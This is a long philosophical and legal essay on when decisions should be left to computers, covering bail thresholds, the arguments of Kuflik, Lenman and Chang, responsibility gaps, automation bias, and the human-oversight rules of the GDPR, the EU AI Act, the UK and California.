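Bail shows how this can happen. Suppose a program recommends jail before trial whenever

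p × H > D

Here *p* is the probability that the defendant will commit a crime if released, *H* is how bad the crime would be, and *D* is how bad it is to jail the defendant. If the programmers set the program to recommend jail above a probability of 20 per cent, they treat the crime as five times as bad as the jailing, and if they set it at 10 per cent, ten times as bad. They may have picked 20 because it is a round number, or because it keeps the city's cells exactly full. The program then applies the same trade-off between safety and liberty to thousands of people, perhaps without anyone having chosen it deliberately.

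Moor wanted people to set the priorities among values, so this cut-off falls under his limit. But if the limit covers every such cut-off, it rules out most of the decisions worth automating, and he thought it would rule out very few. A weaker, more practical version is that people should set the important trade-offs, in a form they can inspect, before a computer applies them. A legislature could debate the ratio for bail and fix it at five to one. It couldn't do this for every trade-off, because a program that learns from examples may contain priorities that nobody has written down.

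### Gifts, crosswords and conversation

Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007) groups Moor's paper with two later ones, by the philosophers Arthur Kuflik and James Lenman, under the heading "What Computers Should Not Do". Kuflik and Lenman both ask what people lose when a machine does something well for them.

In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik imagined a system called Gift-Perfect that stores information about the people its user loves. He only has to type "birthday gift for Mom", and it works out what would make her happy, orders it and pays from his account. The present may be better than anything he would have found, but he has missed much of the point of giving one, which is to think about her and show that he cares. Kuflik adds that effort alone isn't enough, since a man can go to great lengths to buy a present that pleases only himself. He also describes a program that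 solves crosswords faster and more completely than its user can, which is no use to someone who enjoys solving them.

The argument has four steps:

1. Some activities are valuable partly because a particular person does them.
2. If a machine does the activity instead, that part of the value disappears, however good the result.
3. So a better result is not always enough reason to let the machine do it.
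4. If the lost value is greater than the improvement in the result, the person should keep the activity.

Kuflik supports the first step by comparing his examples with the *experience machine*, an imaginary device that gives a person a lifetime of satisfying but unreal experiences. People who would refuse it must care about what they actually do as well as how it feels. The fourth step depends on how much each side is worth, which is harder to judge than the examples suggest because little is at stake in a crossword.

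*On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do* (Lenman, 2001) is also about what people receive from one another. In its story, a composing system called BRANDENBURG VII has stored 24 million hours of magnificent music by 2100, which would take one listener more than 2,700 years to hear. Machines then take over science, conversation and sex, until people stop having children and visiting aliens find the machines composing symphonies with nobody left to hear them.

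Lenman's clearest case is conversation. A woman who tells a friend about her pay rise wants the friend to be pleased for her. A machine could produce the same words as the friend, and she might be unable to tell the difference, but Lenman says it would be fooling her because it doesn't care about her pay. He assumes that the machines in his story aren't people.

Music is a harder case. If we learned that a computer had written Bach's St Matthew Passion, we might stay attached to it because of its long history. Lenman therefore asks about an equally astonishing piece that is five minutes old, written by a machine that can produce a thousand more in a few minutes. He thinks it might move us without interesting us in the way a person's work would.

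Lenman imagines a reader who grants all this but objects that a car is just a car, whoever or whatever makes it. He answers with the example of a dinner party where every guest except one has brought a dish. That guest eats as well as the others but feels uncomfortable, and the others may enjoy the evening less too. For similar reasons, he would rather live in a society where everyone does a little work than in one where a few people do it all and share the products equally. The car matters little by itself, but Lenman thinks the many things people make for each other are worth more to us if everyone has helped to produce them.

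In *Week 8*, a set of lecture notes on applied ethics, Pinkert suggests that the dinner party may really be an example about inequality. If a robot cooked the whole meal, no guest would be the odd one out. The guests might still miss something, but the example would no longer show what they were missing.

Doing some tasks ourselves also has a practical benefit, because it teaches us how they work. *False Frankensteins* (Sabl, 2001) compares three people who need an alphabetical list of names. A clerk who sorts cards by hand discovers that a large pile is easier to sort after dividing it in two. A programmer who automates the job has to understand this too. Someone who clicks "sort" learns nothing about it and may think the task is easy. That could matter if people later have to check the machine's work, but only some people would need to keep the knowledge.

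### From gifts to prison sentences and jobs

If a son chooses a slightly worse birthday present for his mother, they both bear the loss, and she probably likes that he chose it. Judges don't share the prison sentences they impose. They may find meaning in their work, but a defendant shouldn't serve six extra months to make a judge's career more fulfilling. Kuflik's argument covers sentencing only if the judge's involvement is valuable to the defendant or to the public.

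A defendant may benefit from being judged by someone who can care about what she says. Suppose she explains that she stole money to pay for her son's medicine. A judge can be moved by this, even if he decides that it doesn't excuse her. A machine without feelings can reduce the sentence by the right amount, but nobody has cared about what she said, as in Lenman's conversation about the pay rise.

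If having a human judge benefits the defendant, she should be able to give that benefit up. Suppose judges in her city pass unjustly long sentences in 20 of every 100 cases and a program does so in 5. She might well choose the program, and it would be strange to refuse her for the sake of a benefit she doesn't want.

She can't give up the public's interest in the same way. Lenman's idea of a shared contribution fits jury service, in which ordinary citizens help decide how their country treats people accused of crimes. A country that left verdicts to a machine might get more accurate verdicts but lose a practice through which its citizens govern each other. This argument supports juries better than it supports judges, who are few and professional.

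Hiring varies more from case to case. A vet choosing a partner for her small practice will see that person every day, so her choice is part of their relationship, as choosing a gift would be. A supermarket chain with 4,000 applications for jobs stacking shelves has no such relationship with the applicants, who gain little from having a tired manager reject them. If a program chose more fairly, the chain would have almost no reason, on Kuflik's argument, to prefer the manager.

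An institution can sometimes let a machine make the decision and still keep the human contact. A doctor can sincerely comfort a patient about a diagnosis that a machine made. But a judge can't sincerely ask the cashier why he should be lenient if a program has already decided her sentence, and his listening is worth much less to her if he can't act on what he hears.

### Choices between options on a par

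The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices have no best option for even a perfect machine to find. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she says such choices are hard because the options are *on a par*, not because we are ignorant. We can compare options that are on a par, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. In the New Statesman (2021), she gave the example of someone agonising between two careers.

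Suppose a college offers the electrician a teaching job, and she can't rank it above or below running her own business. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year from the college would make teaching the better choice:

if A = B and A⁺ > A, then A⁺ > B

If the $100 makes no difference to her, the options probably weren't equal. She might just be unsure which is better, but Chang thinks some choices would stay hard even for someone who knew all the facts. An ordinary scoring program can't represent such a choice, because it gives each option one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

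Chang thinks that in a hard choice a person can commit to an option and so give herself a reason to prefer it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of choosing a partner. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person to spend her life with, although he was on a par with Tom and Dick before. If she drifts into living with him without committing, he remains on a par with the others. A machine may predict that she will commit to Harry, but it can't make that commitment for her.

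This argument holds even if machines are competent, because there is no right answer for them to find before the electrician commits. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compared letting AI settle such choices to becoming the person one's parents want. She proposes building AI that recognises hard choices and presents them to people. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a recruitment system that would do this by applying the employer's criteria and flagging the hard cases for people to decide.

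A simple version would score candidates for skill and teamwork:

score = w × skill + (1 − w) × teamwork

Suppose the employer thinks any weight *w* between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable.

| Candidate | Skill | Teamwork | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Ben | 6 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Carl ranks last at every weight, so the program can reject him. The order of Ana and Ben depends on the weight, so the program flags them. Raising Ana's teamwork score to 5.1 would not settle their order, much as the extra $100 did not settle the electrician's choice.

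But the program can't distinguish between Ana and Ben being on a par and the employer not having worked out what the job needs. Somebody also had to choose the range of weights. With a range of 0.55 to 0.6, Ana wins at every weight, so the program doesn't flag the pair. Johnson's objection applies here too, because which choices the program treats as hard depends on a judgement about values. And a manager who has to settle forty flagged pairs in a morning may take the first name in each, which is closer to drifting than to committing.

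It also matters whose life the commitment affects. The electrician who commits to teaching mostly shapes her own life, but a manager who commits to Ana also affects Ben's. Tossing a coin would at least have given Ben an equal chance. If the manager instead commits forty times to whichever candidate reminds him of himself, he will end up with a biased workforce, even if he could defend each choice separately.

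The problem is worse in court. If two sentences were on a par, two judges could commit to different ones, and two cashiers would get different punishments for identical thefts. It would be fairer for a legislature to commit to one as a general policy, which a machine could then apply. Chang thinks government policies can be on a par. Her argument gives individuals the best reason to make choices about their own lives themselves, such as whether to accept a cancer treatment that would leave them sterile.

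### Who pays for the worse decision

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a strong objection to keeping decisions about other people in human hands. In the best case from the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a city that jails 10,000 defendants a year before trial could use an algorithm to let 4,190 of them wait at home without any increase in crime. Many could then keep their jobs. Even a quarter of that reduction would keep more than 1,000 people out of jail. It would be hard to tell those people that they are in jail because people find it meaningful to make their own decisions.

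The city could instead use the algorithm's accuracy to prevent crimes while jailing as many people as it does now. If it keeps the judges in charge, some people become victims of crimes that the algorithm would have prevented, and they didn't agree to accept that harm for the sake of human judgement either.

Consequentialists can also accept most of what Kuflik and Lenman say. A mother's pleasure that her son thought about her is one result of his choosing the present. If Gift-Perfect chose it and she never finds out, she still has the pleasure, so a consequentialist who thinks something is missing has to count the son's choosing as valuable in itself. Some are willing to do that and then weigh this value against everything else. It will usually matter most when little else is at stake, and least in a court or an emergency ward.

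Kuflik thinks his examples count against judging everything by results. At the end of his paper, he imagines machines that love and care, and unfailingly do what is just and kind. If morality were only about producing the best results, people might have to obey these machines in everything or get out of their way. Kuflik doubts that morality requires this. He suggests that a decent person's role may simply be to lead her own life honestly, justly and kindly, and to encourage others who can do the same.

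That is persuasive about her own life, but less so if she is a judge and such a machine would decide her cases more justly. Living justly includes not jailing people by mistake when she could avoid it.

The consequentialist argument depends on what "better" means. The bail simulation counted crimes and people in jail, which researchers can measure or estimate. A sentence also has to punish enough but not too much, and researchers can't check afterwards whether its length was right. Anyone who claims that a program sentences better than judges has already decided how much mercy should count against public safety. If the city's people agree on that, and the program does better by their standard, a judge's wish to keep deciding is a poor reason to refuse it. If they disagree, a more accurate program can predict how many thefts each policy would prevent, but they still have to decide how many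 months a cashier should spend locked up to prevent them.

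## Responsibility, and what the law counts as a human decision

Suppose a program sentences the cashier who stole $4,000 to six months too many because a clerk entered someone else's burglary on her record. She will want someone to explain the sentence, correct it, and make up for the time she lost. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation that gave this kind of problem as a reason to keep computers from making any management decisions: "a computer can never be held accountable".

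The slide's conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. Nobody can hold a dog accountable for biting a postman, but the postman can sue its owner. People could answer for a computer's decisions in a similar way, as long as someone is in a position to do so.

### Six senses of "responsible"

People say that a computer is "responsible" for a decision and can mean quite different things by it. Kuflik distinguished six senses, which the mortgage office can illustrate:

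| Sense | Example | Can a computer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The program's output led to the electrician's refusal | Yes |
| Functional role | The program calculates risk, as a heart pumps blood | Yes |
| Moral accountability | The manager can give reasons, consider her objections, apologise and make amends | Not yet |
| Honorific | The manager takes care over how his decisions affect people | Not yet, because it requires accountability |
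| Role | The underwriter has the job of judging loans and answers for how he does it | Only the first half |
| Oversight | A supervisor reviews the program's work and can correct or stop it | It could do the checking but not answer for it |

The last two answers follow from Kuflik's definitions. He described role responsibility as a mixture of having a function and being accountable for it, and oversight as a special kind of role.

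Kuflik thought it would be a mistake, similar to racism, to rule out accountable computers in advance because they aren't flesh and blood. Philosophers disagree about what a computer would need to be accountable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Daniel Dennett thought a machine would need things like knowledge of the world and beliefs about beliefs, and that robots might one day have them. John Snapper thought computers could choose deliberately but couldn't regret a choice, so they couldn't be morally responsible for it.

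A language model can now write the cashier an explanation and an apology, but the reasons it gives may have played no part in her sentence. The apology means little because the model feels no regret and has no money to compensate her.

### Deferring to a machine and keeping watch over it

Kuflik asked how much of a job accountable people could responsibly give a computer without continuing to oversee it. He thought they could give it a great deal, because people already defer to experts. A patient may take a drug on her doctor's advice without being able to check the chemistry. But if the doctor is drunk or prescribes sex with himself as a treatment, she should leave.

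Someone who relies on an expert system may be unable to check its answers while she works, which computer ethicists have called "epistemic enslavement". Rooksby (2009) argued that this is very common and doesn't automatically destroy a person's moral autonomy. Kuflik's example shows why, since a patient who can't judge a prescription can still judge whether to keep trusting her doctor.

Kuflik called this duty *background oversight*. It means reviewing from time to time whether the expert still deserves its authority, staying alert for obvious signs of trouble in between, and taking that authority away if necessary. It is different from being able to override a particular decision. A pilot who thinks he can save 5 per cent on fuel shouldn't take over from a reliable autopilot, but he should if the plane is flying towards a mountain. Because a pilot might imagine the danger, Kuflik suggested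 that two crew members might have to agree before taking over.

Kuflik accepted that some systems, such as the driverless cars Moor discussed, may be safer without an override, as long as people can still withdraw them from use. He believed Moor agreed, because Moor had written that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why they are using it.

For background oversight, the mortgage lender could use the random files that its underwriter decides without the program's answer to stay in practice, if there are enough of them. If the program wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants, the chance that a sample of 50 contains none of these mistakes is

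0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 300 applications, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. The lender also needs underwriters who can recognise a wrongful refusal.

Kuflik argued that anyone qualified to hand over a decision must also be qualified to review the result, unless their faculties have since declined. That is true of one person over a short time, but a lender that hands its decisions to a program in 2026 may have no experienced underwriters left by 2036. It could still legally switch the program off, but it would have nobody to do the work instead. Background oversight therefore also requires keeping a workable alternative to the program.

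### The responsibility gap

Machines that learn make it harder to say who should answer for them. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this no longer works if neither of them can predict, even in principle, how the machine will behave:

1. The manufacturer and operator can't fairly answer for behaviour they could not have predicted.
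2. A learning machine can behave in ways that neither could have predicted.
3. So neither can fairly answer for that behaviour.
4. Society won't realistically stop using such machines, so it will face harms for which traditional ideas of responsibility identify nobody.

Suppose the lender's program keeps learning from repayments and begins to refuse people who apply at three in the morning, many of whom are nurses on night shifts. No programmer wrote this rule, and no manager expected it.

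The first step is the weakest. The managers couldn't have predicted this rule, but they could have predicted that a program left to learn by itself would sometimes pick up a bad one, just as someone who keeps a tiger can predict that it might bite without knowing whom. Kuflik considered this point five years before Matthias, after Moor told him that computers can evolve beyond their original programs. Kuflik replied that whoever made a computer capable of this must still, in some sense, bear the ultimate responsibility.

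This reply works well against managers who never looked at what the program was doing, but less well if they tested it every week and it harmed the nurses anyway. Perhaps then nobody is to blame, as when a careful doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has an unforeseeable reaction. The nurses could still receive compensation. Helen Nissenbaum proposed in the 1990s that the producers of consumer software, and of software with a large effect on society, should be *strictly liable*, meaning they would pay for the harm it does even if nobody proves they were at fault.

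Responsibility is often hard to assign because too many people had a part in the harm, which Nissenbaum called the problem of "many hands". In lending, for example, one company collects the data, another trains the program, a third sells it, and the lender chooses the cut-off. The programmer may have made the mistake, while the underwriter who used the program caused the harm. Hedlund (2020), in *När maskiner fattar beslut*, suggests that responsibility may be blurred rather than missing, and that developers, distributors, users and policy makers need to share it. She also separates blame for past harm from responsibility for preventing future harm, which can fall on whoever has the power and resources to act, even if they didn't cause the problem.

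That gives the lender a duty to fix the program, no matter who wrote it. But sharing responsibility among five organisations can leave each waiting for the others to act, so someone has to decide in advance who will check for what.

### Interfaces that distance people from harm

A person who is clearly responsible for a decision may not feel responsible when making it on a computer. Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can act as a *moral buffer*, letting people distance themselves from the harm they do.

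One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a tool hospitals use to help judge when further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. But if its predictions keep proving accurate, overworked staff may come to follow them by default, and then tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off the life support. The tool would then be replacing their judgment instead of supporting it, even though nobody had changed the software or the hospital's rules. Cummings presented this as a danger and didn't report that it had happened.

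Her military example happened during the Iraq war, when the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. This arrangement, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it, is level 6 on the scale used earlier for the mortgage office. The displays were also confusing and the operators poorly trained, so we can't tell from the shootdowns how much a sense of distance contributed.

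Cummings supported her claim about distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments from the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were real electric shocks to another person. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, and 35 per cent when they couldn't. This is evidence that distance matters, but no computer recommended the shocks. An underwriter who never meets the electrician was also distant from her before the lender bought any software, though a program may add to the distance by giving him something else to blame.

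Cummings also described a flight simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors from relying on automation. So telling an underwriter that he will have to explain a sample of his decisions might make him more careful. Adding more reviewers may not, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

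### Why the machine may need to be better than its supervisor

Care may not be enough if the job itself is one that people can't do. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues applied decades of research on pilots, ship crews and drivers to programs that help make decisions. They identified four reasons why people supervise reliable machines badly:

- The machine may be too fast or too complex for them to follow.
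- They can't pay attention for long when almost nothing happens.
- They come to trust a machine that is usually right.
- They lose skills they no longer practise.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the person who must judge whether its decisions are acceptable has "an impossible task".

Zerilli and colleagues concluded that, with a few exceptions, nobody should use a decision-making tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a person. Agencies can't rely on human supervisors to catch enough of a weaker tool's errors. Suppose a benefits agency's officials get 60 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and the agency is considering a program that gets 80 wrong. It expects the officials to catch half the program's errors, which would leave 40. If they stop checking properly and catch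 only 5, 75 errors will remain, which is 15 more than the officials made on their own.

A program only slightly better than officials can still be an improvement, even if nobody checks it. If the program gets 55 cases wrong and the officials get 60 wrong, five more people get the right answer. But a small advantage in testing can disappear in real use when applicants or rules change, and by then the officials may be out of practice. A program can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, while officials' mistakes tend to vary. These are good reasons to require a larger advantage, though they don't show how large it should be. Demanding near-perfection could keep a worse human system going for years.

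The exceptions include tools so plainly imperfect that people stay alert while using them. For most other cases, Zerilli and colleagues preferred to divide the work so that the machine does only the parts it can do reliably. They described a program that New Zealand's accident compensation agency planned to introduce in 2018. The agency received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96 per cent. The program would accept simple claims, such as one for stitching a cut, and pass the rest to staff. Like CLUES in the mortgage office, it couldn't refuse anyone, so it would never wrongly turn an injured person away, though it could still cost the agency money by approving a bad claim.

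### Decisions based solely on automated processing

European law treats a decision differently depending on whether a person has really made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

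An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. So even if the electrician's lender can lawfully let a program refuse her, she can ask for someone to look at her hospital contract.

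Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". If any human action were enough to avoid it, the lender could simply pay someone to click "accept". Hedlund explains that software may prepare the material for a decision, but a person must make the decision in reality and not just symbolically. Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the program's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

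The legal test is whether a person judged the case, whatever the lender calls the arrangement. This is close to the distinction between supporting human decision-makers and replacing them.

### When a score is already the decision

A lender can also buy its assessment of a borrower from another company. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sends the score to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

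In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score about a person can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling applies when another organisation "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to begin, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

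The Court wanted to prevent a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have to ask the bank to explain it, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but could say it hadn't made the decision. This is an example of the problem of many hands. The Court dealt with it by placing duties on the company that could explain the score.

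The ruling also means that Article 22 can still apply to the earlier steps when a person makes the final decision. But the Court didn't say how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly." A bank might use a score as one of ten considerations, or it might read the whole file and nearly always agree with the score. Counting how often the bank's decision matches the score won't distinguish these cases. One would have to find out what the bank would have decided with a different score.

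### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people rights after an organisation has automated a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits.

The person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires that the person can remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisation using a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training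 and authority, and support them.

Article 14's requirements concern what people are able to do. A lender could give an underwriter a well-designed interface, a course on automation bias and a stop button, and the underwriter could still approve everything. The article addresses Cummings's worry about interfaces more directly than it addresses the evidence that warnings and training often fail to keep people alert.

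The requirements for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with high-risk uses, such as credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

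### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

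The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations that further define what counts as meaningful. This definition is clearer than the word "solely" alone, but the consequences are now milder when a decision counts as solely automated.

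California's privacy regulations contain a more detailed test. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as employment, housing and health care, and businesses already using it have until January 2027 to comply. A business avoids these rules only if a human reviewer does three things:

1. The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
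2. The reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information.
3. The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

In September 2026, California also adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The reach of such a ban, like that of Article 22, depends on how much a manager must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

### The official who approves 98 per cent

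Suppose an official in a benefits office receives a program's recommendations to grant or refuse disability payments. He accepts 98 per cent of them and spends less than a minute on each. He has the authority to change any of them, and his name is on every decision letter.

A reviewer who approves 98 per cent of a program's recommendations isn't necessarily a rubber stamp, because the approval rate doesn't measure whether he changes the right ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, he changes 200. If the program made 200 mistakes and he changed exactly those, he reviewed perfectly. If he picked 200 at random, he corrected about 4 of the 200 mistakes and spoiled about 196 good decisions.

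The time he spends on each file is more revealing, but how much he needs depends on the file. A minute may be enough to renew a payment for someone who lost a leg, but nobody can read forty pages of medical reports in that time. The office could learn more by adding 50 files with known mistakes to his normal work. Zerilli and colleagues thought such "catch trials" were promising but wanted more research on them. If he finds 45 of the 50 mistakes, he is fast because he is skilled, but if he finds only 3, the program is making the decisions.

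The laws would treat him differently. Suppose he reads only the recommendation and finds 3.

| Law | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is solely automated, because he has authority but doesn't consider the relevant data. The office needs an exception, such as a national law with safeguards |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The system is high-risk. The office may be breaking its duty to support him if it gives him too many files to oversee properly |
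| UK rules | His involvement isn't meaningful. Because disability claims use health data, the stricter limits apply |
| California privacy regulations | They cover businesses and not public offices. A company manager who worked this way would fail the second condition |

If he finds 45, he has a good claim to be making the decision under Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling could still matter if he gives the recommendation great weight. But that case concerned a score that one company sent to another. Here the same office has the program and makes the final decision, so the claimant knows whom to ask, and a court is less certain to treat the recommendation as a separate decision.

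These laws don't settle how much he is personally to blame. If his supervisor expects 450 files a day, he has about a minute for each and can't do the job as described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey cites Kimberly Cass's argument that an expert is less responsible for following a system's advice if a policy forces him to, or if he lacks the information to judge it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system he had little control over, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

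### Whether required oversight makes things worse

Ben Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can do harm by making people feel protected. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that requiring it anyway helps governments justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, and lets agencies and the companies that sell to them blame the people operating the system.

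In the benefits office, someone might object that the program often misreads medical reports. The minister can truthfully answer that an official reviews every case. This sounds reassuring, but if the official catches only 3 of every 50 mistakes, the review leaves most of them uncorrected. Without the official, the minister would have to defend the program itself.

One reply is that Green has shown only that bad oversight fails. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can work if the person has enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. The official has enough power but, with a minute per file, not enough knowledge. The list helps an office see what to fix, but an office could tick off all four conditions without testing whether its officials catch mistakes.

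Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and proposes designing institutions to allow for this. Courts and parliaments already work partly this way, with limited terms, decisions by several people, and outside review. A benefits office could move officials between jobs before they grow complacent and have someone else check a sample of their work. This is more realistic than relying on one person to stay alert, although a second reviewer may be just as inclined to trust the program.

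A human reviewer can also help in ways other than catching errors. A claimant may want to explain to someone why she missed her medical appointment, and the program may have no place to record the reason. But this is a reason to let her talk to an official who has time to listen, and an office could do that without making officials click through 450 files a day.

Green wants to move the burden from the official to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This resembles Kuflik's background oversight, but it starts before the machine has any authority that people could revoke.

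The reviewers would still be people, and they could be misled by a company's figures or lose attention during a 300-page report. But they would have months rather than a minute, and they could spot patterns of errors more easily by looking at thousands of results together. However, the process would delay good programs, and claimants would meanwhile depend on officials, who also make mistakes.

Under Green's proposal, the benefits office would run the test with 50 faulty files before buying the program. If officials with a minute per file caught only 3, the office could give them fewer files and more time for each. Or it could admit that the program would be making the decisions, and ask the public to approve it on that basis.
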